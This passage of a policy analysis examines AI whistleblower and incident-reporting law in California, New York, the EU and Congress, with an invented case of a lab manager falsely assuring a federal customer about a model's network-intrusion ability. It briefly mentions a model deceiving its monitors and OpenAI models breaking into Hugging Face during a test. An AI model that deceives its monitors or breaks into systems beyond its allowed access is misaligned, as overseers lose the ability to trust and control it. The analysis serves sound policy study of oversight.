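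California may soon expand its requirements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing during and after training, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

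### Models below the threshold

The 10²⁶ threshold leaves out more models than its drafters may have expected. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less computing power than the threshold.

SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a model can cross the threshold after its first stage of training. Counting those later stages doesn't seem to change the result here, because Anthropic's figure already includes them, according to a clarification from the company's Sam McCandlish cited in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

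The effect depends on which part of the law is at issue, because the threshold applies to companies and to models separately:

| | One model above 10²⁶ | No model above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company a frontier developer? | Yes | No |
| Must it report incidents involving its larger models? | Yes | It has none |
| Must it report incidents involving its smaller models? | No, though the law encourages it | No |
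| Does SB 53 protect its safety staff who warn about a smaller model? | Yes | No |

Kaplan's "most" implies that some Claude models used more than 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But if one of its smaller models deceived the company's monitors, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to tell the state. The law would still protect its safety staff, because the employment part covers "foundation models", a category with no minimum size. If a rival reached the same capability without ever crossing the 10²⁶ threshold, SB 53 would neither require it to report nor protect its staff.

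According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the yearly review of the definitions that replaced this power. The first review is due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

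Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's restraint but accepts that the definition of a frontier model needs improvement. Lowering the computing threshold would cover today's more efficient models, but only until training became more efficient again. A test based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely. But a company might not know whether the law covered it until it had built the model, and SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that developers can apply before training begins.

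### Which employees California protects

The employment rules protect only a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher who ran the virus test almost certainly qualifies. A programmer who came across the result while fixing a database probably doesn't, and neither does the salesperson.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The employee can then tell:

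- the state attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list omits journalists, the public and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law to a government agency, so the salesperson could still safely report the false assurance as a violation of SB 53. The general law would not protect the programmer who warned about a danger that broke no law.

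Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. That could help the researcher whose manager wants to keep to the release date, because the result would eventually reach people above the manager. But if the release is three weeks away, they might not see it in time.

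An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a court order while the case continues. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees considerably, because employers seldom record that they fired someone for complaining.

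Critics think too few people can use the whistleblower protections in California's AI law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticized the law but credited it with protecting internal reports and making employers tell staff about their rights. "Illusion" seems too harsh for a safety evaluator, who gains a good deal, but it fairly describes the position of the programmer, and of an outside tester, since the protections are for employees.

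### When a danger is substantial and specific

California's wording swaps the two adjectives in a phrase from the federal law that protects government employees. Under that law, employees may report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" without alleging that anyone broke the law. A federal appeals court considered the phrase in 2008 in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that understaffing put people at risk. The court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

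California's courts don't have to follow that decision, but the same questions are useful for assessing the virus result. The possible harm is as serious as any, and release is only weeks away. The likelihood of harm is difficult to judge because the researcher has run the test only once. The researcher would be much safer sending an email with the prompts, the model's answers and a virologist's opinion of them than one saying that the model seemed dangerous.

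SB 53 requires more than the federal phrase because the danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. A flaw that could poison 20 people would be a specific and substantial danger, but it would fall short of the law's threshold of more than 50 people. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough, so someone who honestly overestimates it should still be protected.

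Employers reasonably worry about such broad wording, because competent researchers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. That is usually harder to judge than whether an invoice is forged. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by limiting whom staff can tell. A mistaken report to the attorney general takes up some of the lab's time, but a mistaken leak of a weapons-related test could do real damage.

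### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed it in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

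| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, in operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, with room for exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | None separately |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

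Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the New York law, and that an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law's definition of an incident includes the same kind of deception by a model as California's.

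MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. New York's general labour law limits the effect of this change, because it already protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths and applies whatever the person's job. The programmer who came across the virus result would therefore be better protected in New York than in California, although people in New York are normally expected to try to tell their employer before going to a public body.

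The European threshold is ten times lower than California's, so it covers many more models. It is only a presumption, so a company can argue that a model above it isn't dangerous enough to regulate. The Commission can also designate a model below it for regulation.

In the EU, a "serious incident" generally means actual harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice for these models gives companies two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. Companies that signed the code also send the Commission a safety report when they release a model. That report should include the virus result even if no one has been hurt.

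EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors and job applicants. The protection normally covers reports of a breach, not of a danger alone. But the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a lab that ignored the virus result and released the model would probably be in breach. Unlike SB 53, EU law would also protect the researcher for going to the press if the public were in imminent danger.

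### The dispute over OpenAI's confidentiality agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, wanted to warn the public. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company made him choose between signing a lifelong promise not to disparage it and risk losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign. After press coverage that May, OpenAI said it would not enforce such terms against former staff.

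In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because many of the risks they feared came from conduct that wasn't yet illegal. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The next month, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up their right to government whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

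SB 53 now forbids a frontier developer from using a contract to stop covered employees from making a protected report. It wouldn't have covered Kokotajlo, who had left the company and wanted to address the public. The law refers only to employees, and the public isn't among the recipients it lists. A California lab can still use an ordinary confidentiality agreement to keep a researcher from describing an unpublished test to a newspaper.

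Retaliation also remains hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's rules on proof were written for disputes like this one, but they wouldn't apply to a serious child-safety concern that didn't threaten more than 50 lives, unless the company had also broken SB 53.

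None of this measures how many AI employees fear retaliation. The anonymous signatures show that some did, but 13 people who chose to write a letter are not a representative sample. Surveys of lab staff have a similar problem, because those most afraid of being identified have the most reason not to answer. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly anonymised information about covered employees' reports. Few reports could mean that labs are safe, that staff are frightened or that few people know about the law.

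### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It has no computing threshold and isn't limited to safety staff. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology;
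- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

According to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, the bill would let people take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. A researcher earning $300,000 a year who got the job back after 18 months would receive $900,000 in back pay. An employer couldn't use a contract to make staff give up these rights.

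The wording about dangers may not protect the researcher's first report of the virus result to the manager. It covers reports of a *failure to respond*, and at that point the lab hasn't had a chance to respond. A court would probably be reluctant to leave that first warning unprotected, but the drafters could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act argue that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from coming forward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups argued for the bill in a letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee is responsible for it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further, because they think whistleblower laws work only when legislators tailor them to an industry.

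The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Legisletter's page on the bill, updated in June, showed no progress beyond referral to Cassidy's committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A different proposal could weaken the existing protections. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. SB 53 yields to federal law wherever Congress overrides it, so unless the draft replaced California's employment rules with its own, the researcher could lose the right to sue that SB 53 provides.

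### Protection without payment, duties without leniency

Prosecutors offer money to employees who report misconduct and leniency to companies that report themselves, but the AI laws offer neither. Under these laws, a researcher who persuades a lab to delay a dangerous model keeps their job, as they would have if they had said nothing. Employees can receive damages and back pay only after retaliation, as compensation for what they lost.

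The same person can still benefit from both systems. The awards pilot gives employees no right to sue over retaliation, but SB 53 protects a covered employee's report to "a federal authority", which includes prosecutors. If the researcher tells prosecutors about the false assurance, California law would protect the researcher's job while the Justice Department considers whether to pay an award.

A company gets less out of reporting. Filing an incident report on time saves it from a penalty for failing to file, but SB 53 guarantees no leniency for whatever caused the incident. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, and a report that a model has been deceiving its monitors may well lead the attorney general to ask whether the developer followed it. Reporting could therefore expose the company to a $1 million penalty for breaching its framework. Proposals to shield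 test results would address part of this problem.

The modest penalty limits the damage, but $1 million also does little to deter a company from staying silent if it expects a report to delay a valuable product by months. The reports are at least exempt from California's public records law, so a developer can tell the state without automatically telling its competitors.

### When a required report makes a later one involuntary

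SB 53 normally requires a lab to report to a California office, not to the Justice Department. Under the CEP's wording, the lab's later report to prosecutors should therefore count as voluntary, as it should for a contractor that must report fraud to its customer. However, the Department's general principles leave some doubt.

The 24-hour rule brings the duties closer together, because the appropriate authority for a biological attack in progress may be the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department. The lab could argue that the law let it choose a different agency, but that would be an uncomfortable argument to make to prosecutors whose leniency it wanted.

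Whether the duties conflict depends on what each report must contain. California asks for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't ask who was to blame or whether anyone lied, both of which prosecutors want to know.

| What happened | Does SB 53 require an incident report? | Is there a possible federal crime? | Could a later report to prosecutors be voluntary? |
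|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model can help make a virus | No | No | The lab has no crime to report |
| A manager hides the result from a federal customer | No | Yes | SB 53 is no obstacle, but the contractor's duty to report fraud may be |
| A model deceives its monitors and increases catastrophic risk | Yes | No | The lab has no crime to report |
| A manager lies to a federal customer about that deception | Yes for the deception, no for the lie | Yes | Probably, as far as SB 53 is concerned |
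| Staff deliberately use a model for a cyberattack that kills people | Probably, if the attack meets the definition of an incident | Yes | Doubtful, because the incident is also the crime |

In the fourth case, the model's deception and the manager's lie are connected but separate facts. Suppose the lab discovers the deception on 1 March and reports it to California on 16 March, the last permitted day. On 20 March its lawyers find an email in which the manager told the customer that nothing had gone wrong. The lab has already met its duty under SB 53, which did not cover the email. If it goes to prosecutors that week, it can say with some confidence that it disclosed the lie voluntarily.

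Waiting would be risky because California may pass an incident report to the federal government, and SB 53 sets no timetable for doing so. If the FBI received the report in April and started asking what the customer had been told, a self-report from the lab in May might come after an imminent threat of investigation, or after prosecutors had found the email themselves. The 120-day exception probably wouldn't help, because it covers whistleblower tips, not referrals from a state agency.

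To reduce the risk, the lab can approach prosecutors as soon as its lawyers suspect a crime and give them the facts about the people involved, which California didn't ask for. This is safer than telling the state as little as possible. The form lends itself to short answers, but a statement so selective that it misled the state about catastrophic risk could itself violate SB 53.

If the incident a lab is required to report is also the crime, the lab may get only near-miss terms. In the earlier example, that meant a fine of $14 million to $28 million instead of none.

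Such overlaps should be rare for now, because most of the incidents that California requires labs to report involve death or injury, and few would also be crimes by the company. They would become more common if California widened its definition to include break-ins by AI agents that hurt nobody. That change would bring more warnings, but it would also give labs more reason to consider, before each report, whether making it would lose them a declination.

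## What a researcher's discovery sets in motion inside a lab

Whether a lab reports a problem depends on the researcher who finds it, the manager responsible for the model and the company's lawyer. Under prosecutors' rules, each has different things to gain and lose by reporting, and the balance changes from week to week. The case below is invented.

### An invented case

A Californian lab sells a model to a federal agency, which has paid $20 million for it so far. In the spring, the manager in charge of the product assured the agency in writing that the model could not break into a defended computer network without human help. The manager had seen only one test, which stopped after four hours, when the model had got past two of five layers of defence. The manager turned down a request for a longer run.

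#### Day 0: the finding

In the autumn a researcher runs the longer test. In four out of ten attempts, the model gets through all five layers and takes control of a simulated network. The researcher doesn't know about the assurance. They can save the logs and repeat the test, risking little more than embarrassment if a fault in the set-up caused the result.

The manager knows about the assurance but not the new result, and could still correct an apparently honest mistake by commissioning a proper test. The lawyer knows nothing yet and so cannot act, although one of the lab's contracts is already at risk.

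#### Day 3: the internal report

The researcher finds the assurance in a sales presentation and sends a written report to the legal department, copying the manager. A formal report is worth making even for someone whose job is to report test results. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that an employer may argue that a tester who raised a concern was "merely doing their job" and so is not protected as a whistleblower. The report also starts the 120-day window, which closes on day 123.

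The lawyer now knows that the lab may have misled the government, and can order staff to keep their records, have someone repeat the test and stop anyone from giving the assurance again. If the lab delays, it could lose its declination. The manager can still tell the agency the truth, at the risk of losing the contract. Instead, on day 14, the manager signs a renewal form that repeats the assurance, which looks like a lie even if the spring statement was only careless.

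#### Day 30: the interviews

An outside law firm interviews both the researcher and the manager. The researcher has done nothing wrong and can answer freely, but may now be known as the person who caused the investigation. The manager needs a separate lawyer, because refusing to answer risks dismissal and the answers could lead to prosecution. The manager also can't count on a non-prosecution agreement, having led the scheme.

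The company's lawyer has the test logs, the renewal form and an email showing that the manager received the result 11 days before signing. That is enough for the lab to report now and add details later. If it waits and prosecutors call first, it could lose its chance of a declination.

#### Day 60: the researcher considers a tip

The researcher has heard only that the matter is "under review", and the agency is still using the model. If prosecutors eventually secured forfeiture of all $20 million, a whistleblower award could reach $6 million, though the Justice Department's presumption of payment covers only $3 million of that.

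The researcher also has a valuable job to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Sayidali and colleagues say staff at private labs can often sell their shares only in sales the company controls. A foreign researcher who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

Ganz and Koch point to a California rule that gives the researcher some protection. It presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, which here means until day 93. The researcher's confidentiality agreement probably can't legally bar a tip about fraud. But Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that such agreements deter people who don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

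Neither the manager nor the lawyer knows whether the researcher has already written to prosecutors. Pressing the researcher for an answer could look like an attempt to stop a tip. The lawyer can remove the uncertainty only by persuading the lab to report. The manager stands to lose whether the lab or the researcher reports.

#### Day 120: three days left

If the lab still hasn't reported, its lawyer will have to explain why it waited another 90 days when the case was fairly clear on day 30. The researcher has three days left to send a tip that could still be treated as if it were sent on day 3. The manager can do little except cooperate.

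None of these deadlines has required anyone to make the model safer.

### Without the assurance

Suppose instead that the lab sold the agency the same model without mentioning cyberattacks, and had no duty to mention them. The model would be just as dangerous, but most of the incentives would disappear.

| | With the false assurance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's main risk | Prison | Blame for a poor decision |
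| What the lab can gain from prosecutors | A declination, if it names the manager | Nothing, because it has no crime to report |
| The researcher's possible award | Up to $6 million | None |
| Last day to use the window | Day 123 | None |
| Protection from retaliation in California | For reporting the fraud, and possibly under SB 53 | Under SB 53, if the danger is great enough |
| Federal immunity for giving officials trade secrets | Yes, for a confidential report of a suspected offence | No |

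The last row matters because logs of how a model broke into a network may well contain trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that federal immunity from trade-secret claims covers a confidential disclosure to officials only if its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 limits the contracts a lab can use against its safety staff, but those limits aren't immunity from a trade-secret claim.

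A lab can put itself in the right-hand column by promising less, so fraud law gives it a reason to keep its safety claims vague. A federal agency can respond by refusing to buy without a specific assurance, but a small customer has less bargaining power. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, identified a similar problem with whistleblower laws. If these laws protected only reports that a company had broken its own policies, companies would have a reason not to adopt strong ones.

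### Faster escalation

In the invented case, the company's lawyer learns of the finding within three days and has good reason to take it to the board, because a deadline is running and someone may already be writing to prosecutors.

Labs do escalate serious incidents. OpenAI, for example, had its board's Safety and Security Committee oversee its review of the Hugging Face break-in. But that incident had an outside victim that had already disclosed it publicly, so it is weak evidence of how prosecutors' rules affect labs. No lab is known to have taken a test result to its board because of those rules. It seems reasonable to infer that a lab would do so if a manager might have lied to the government.

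The better objection is that lawyers and directors may spend their time on the wrong problem. They need to know who said what to the agency, and a lab can investigate that promptly while neglecting to find out whether the agency should disconnect the model.

### Fewer tests and thinner records

The researcher's email is the best evidence that the manager knew the assurance was false. A manager who understands this may not order the next test, or may ask to hear the result by phone. The concern also applies to civil suits. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that the information AI companies produce to account for their systems can make it easier to sue them.

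The closest documented behaviour comes from Meta, a social media company facing civil lawsuits. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) covers four internal documents in which Meta's researchers passed on its lawyers' advice. Judge Yvonne Williams found that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" work on harm to teenagers. Two of the documents concerned findings about teenagers' vulnerability that government investigators might use against the company.

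Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

The best-documented conduct at an AI lab is evidence against this. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts it had missed. It searched those too and disclosed a fourth incident. It could not have done this with sparse records. But these incidents were apparently accidents, which are easier to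 disclose than a manager's lie.

No AI lab is known to have cut back its tests or records because of prosecutors' rules, and labs need tests to improve their models and persuade customers to buy them. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, and researchers can still testify about work whose records are gone. Six whistleblowers made disclosures to the Senate in connection with a 2025 hearing on allegations that Meta had buried child-safety research, according to a letter by Senator Grassley (2026). The greater risk is probably that labs never order some tests, since researchers would then have no results to disclose.

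### When a manager prefers not to know

The manager in the invented case turned down a longer test before giving the first assurance. If the manager did this to avoid knowing the answer, not knowing it may not work as a defence.

Fraud normally requires knowledge, but courts can treat deliberate ignorance, or "wilful blindness", as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. A person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

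The short test could satisfy the first part. The model had got past two layers in four hours, so the manager may have strongly suspected it would get past the rest. An email saying "let's not run this until the contract is signed" would help prosecutors prove both parts. But if the manager honestly expected the model to fail and refused the test because it was expensive, that would be carelessness, which is not enough. Cancelling a scheduled test would also be stronger evidence than never thinking of one.

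The civil standard is easier to meet. Under the False Claims Act, a person acts "knowingly" if they are deliberately ignorant of the truth or recklessly disregard it, and the government can recover three times its losses. The lab might therefore have to pay even if the manager avoids a conviction.

All this depends on the lab having given an assurance, because a lab that promises nothing commits no fraud by declining to test. Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, has recommended that Congress create a duty to test for capabilities that people could misuse. A lab that failed to test would then break the law even if it had told its customers nothing.

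### Findings routed through lawyers

Labs could also have researchers send worrying results to the legal department first, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the results from prosecutors. No AI lab is known to have hidden a dangerous result this way, and a lawyer's involvement can be innocent. Savage (2025), a former Meta researcher, quotes the company in written answers to the Senate as saying that its lawyers "have long partnered with research teams" and that there is nothing controversial about advising researchers on privilege.

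Courts have disagreed about how far privilege protects such advice. Privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, and Williams applied a broad version of that exception to Meta's documents. Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that a federal judge in California declined to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's order in place in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

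A ruling in May gives a lab little reason to rely on this tactic. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge let Meta withhold an employee's messages with lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered it to produce the original deck. A lab might keep its lawyers' advice confidential and still have to hand over the test log. If it wants cooperation credit, it must also give prosecutors the facts.

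Even so, the practice could do harm. Privilege depends on confidentiality, so lawyers will want few people to see the result, and the engineers who could fix the model may not be among them. The best reply to this objection is that a lawyer who hears about a result early can prevent a crime. If the lab's lawyer had checked the renewal form first, the manager might not have sent the agency a false one.

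### Reports that prosecutors cannot assess

Suppose the researcher writes to prosecutors on day 60 and tells them that a model took over a simulated network in four attempts out of ten. Few prosecutors could judge alone whether this makes the assurance false, because that depends on how closely the simulation resembled a defended network and whether anyone was playing the defender.

Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI have ready access to technical experts, because its response may be weak without them. Bullock and Arnold raised a related concern in California, where they expected that by default there would be no clear chain of command for processing such reports and passing them to decision-makers. Both concerns are predictions, and no public case shows prosecutors mishandling a report from inside an AI lab.

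Prosecutors can reply that they hire experts for technical frauds, and that they need to prove someone lied, not how dangerous the model is. A jury can understand that the manager read "the model got through" and then signed a form saying that it couldn't. This is a good answer for the fraud case, but it doesn't help an agency that has to decide this week whether to keep using the model.

Better tips would reduce the problem. AIWI, a non-profit that Koch runs, has a service that lets insiders question independent technical experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The researcher could use it to check how much the simulation proves before writing to anyone.

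### Protecting honest test results

Lawmakers could remove one reason to avoid testing by protecting labs from liability for what their own tests reveal. Texas has partly done this with its AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, which gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including attacks by its own testers (DLA Piper, 2025). That defence would not help a lab against a federal fraud charge.

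Most other proposals are meant for people outside the lab. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) seeks protection for independent researchers who test companies' models. CyberScoop describes a similar framework from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find software flaws. Neither is aimed at employees who test their own lab's model.

The obvious abuse is for a manager to order a test so that the lab can "discover" what the manager already knew. ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model law for US states on companies' environmental audits, addresses a similar risk by denying protection to companies that wilfully disregard the law or repeatedly break it.

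Labs could also stretch the meaning of "test". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to report certain events only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

The scope of any protection matters most when someone has lied. In the invented case, lawmakers might want to protect the day 0 test result but not the form the manager signed on day 14. But prosecutors need the result to prove that the form was false, so a rule that kept test results out of court altogether would protect the lie too. A safer rule would bar penalties for the result itself but let prosecutors use it as evidence of what the manager knew.

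### Confidential reports, as in aviation

American pilots, mechanics and other aviation staff can report safety problems to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA, the aviation regulator, waives a fine or licence suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within 10 days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached.

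An AI reporting system on those terms would suit cases where there is a finding but no assurance, for which prosecutors offer nothing. The researcher could report the result in confidence, and others could learn from it. But if the report mentioned the false renewal form, it would go to prosecutors.

The idea has many supporters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the aviation system as an example of confidential reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on that system to argue for separating AI incident reports from liability. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites European aviation rules as proof that regulations can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

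The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, has made the most concrete proposal, a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) modeled on NASA's system. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced it in August. Members would send a confidential report within four business days if an AI system broke into someone else's system, and would also report certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A successful attack on a simulated network may well not count. SAFE also offers no legal protection to companies that report. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no neutral public body to fill NASA's role.

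Aviation's incident reporting system may not transfer well to AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that the aviation system has received more than two million reports, but a railway system modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. They doubt that AI developers would join readily, because competition makes developers secretive. The AI industry also has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

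A lab could abuse such a system by reporting minor failures to gain protection while not reporting serious ones. A reader of Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see on radar that a plane is in the wrong place, even if nobody reports it, but an AI regulator has no equivalent tool.

### Credit for finding your own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards companies that look for their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA cancels the part of a civil penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation if the company found the violation through a systematic audit and meets eight other conditions. If the company found it some other way, the EPA cuts that part by 75 per cent. The agency can still recover what the company gained from the violation.

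Suppose a company owed the EPA $10 million for the seriousness of a violation and had gained $4 million from it. It would pay $4 million if its audit system had found the violation, and $6.5 million if someone had found it by chance. The CEP offers no extra reduction for finding a violation through an audit. The EPA also won't recommend prosecuting a company that discloses a crime and meets the conditions, even without an audit.

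The deadlines are much tighter than the CEP's. A company must disclose within 21 days after any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, and must usually correct it within 60. In the invented case, a similar AI policy would require a report by day 24 and a correction by day 63. Of the four remedies, only this one sets a fixed deadline for correcting the violation.

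No prominent proposal seems to apply this model to AI, and some of its conditions would suit AI poorly. The EPA excludes violations found through legally required tests, so each new testing duty would shrink the set of findings that an AI version could reward. It also excludes violations that cause serious harm or may present an imminent and substantial danger, which could rule out the most important findings. An AI version also couldn't reward a lab for disclosing a finding that involves no violation, because there would be no penalty to reduce.

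The policy gives companies an incentive to leave a violation unreported until an audit can appear to discover it. The 21-day rule discourages this only if someone can prove when an employee first knew about the violation, which again depends on honest records.

### Awards without a forfeiture

Paying the researcher for the warning itself would restore the incentive to report when there is no fraud. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not do this. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the bill offers no cash awards, and that Congress typically provides them only when it passes broad standards for an industry. No detailed proposal to pay lab employees for warnings about dangers that break no law seems to have attracted much attention.

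WHIP and bug bounties are partial models. WHIP doesn't depend on a forfeiture, but it still requires a crime. Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who find flaws in their software, don't require a crime. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to establish them for AI safety. A public fund could go further and pay an employee, say, $250,000 for reporting a dangerous capability that independent testers confirmed and the lab failed to address within 30 days of an internal report.

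Such a fund would tempt researchers to exaggerate. They could adjust a test until the model did something alarming, or report a problem so vaguely that the lab missed the 30-day deadline. Evaluators would also collect a bounty for work the lab already paid them to do. Independent confirmation would catch some of this, but the government would need testers who could tell a dangerous model from a badly designed test, and it would have to pay them whether or not they found anything.
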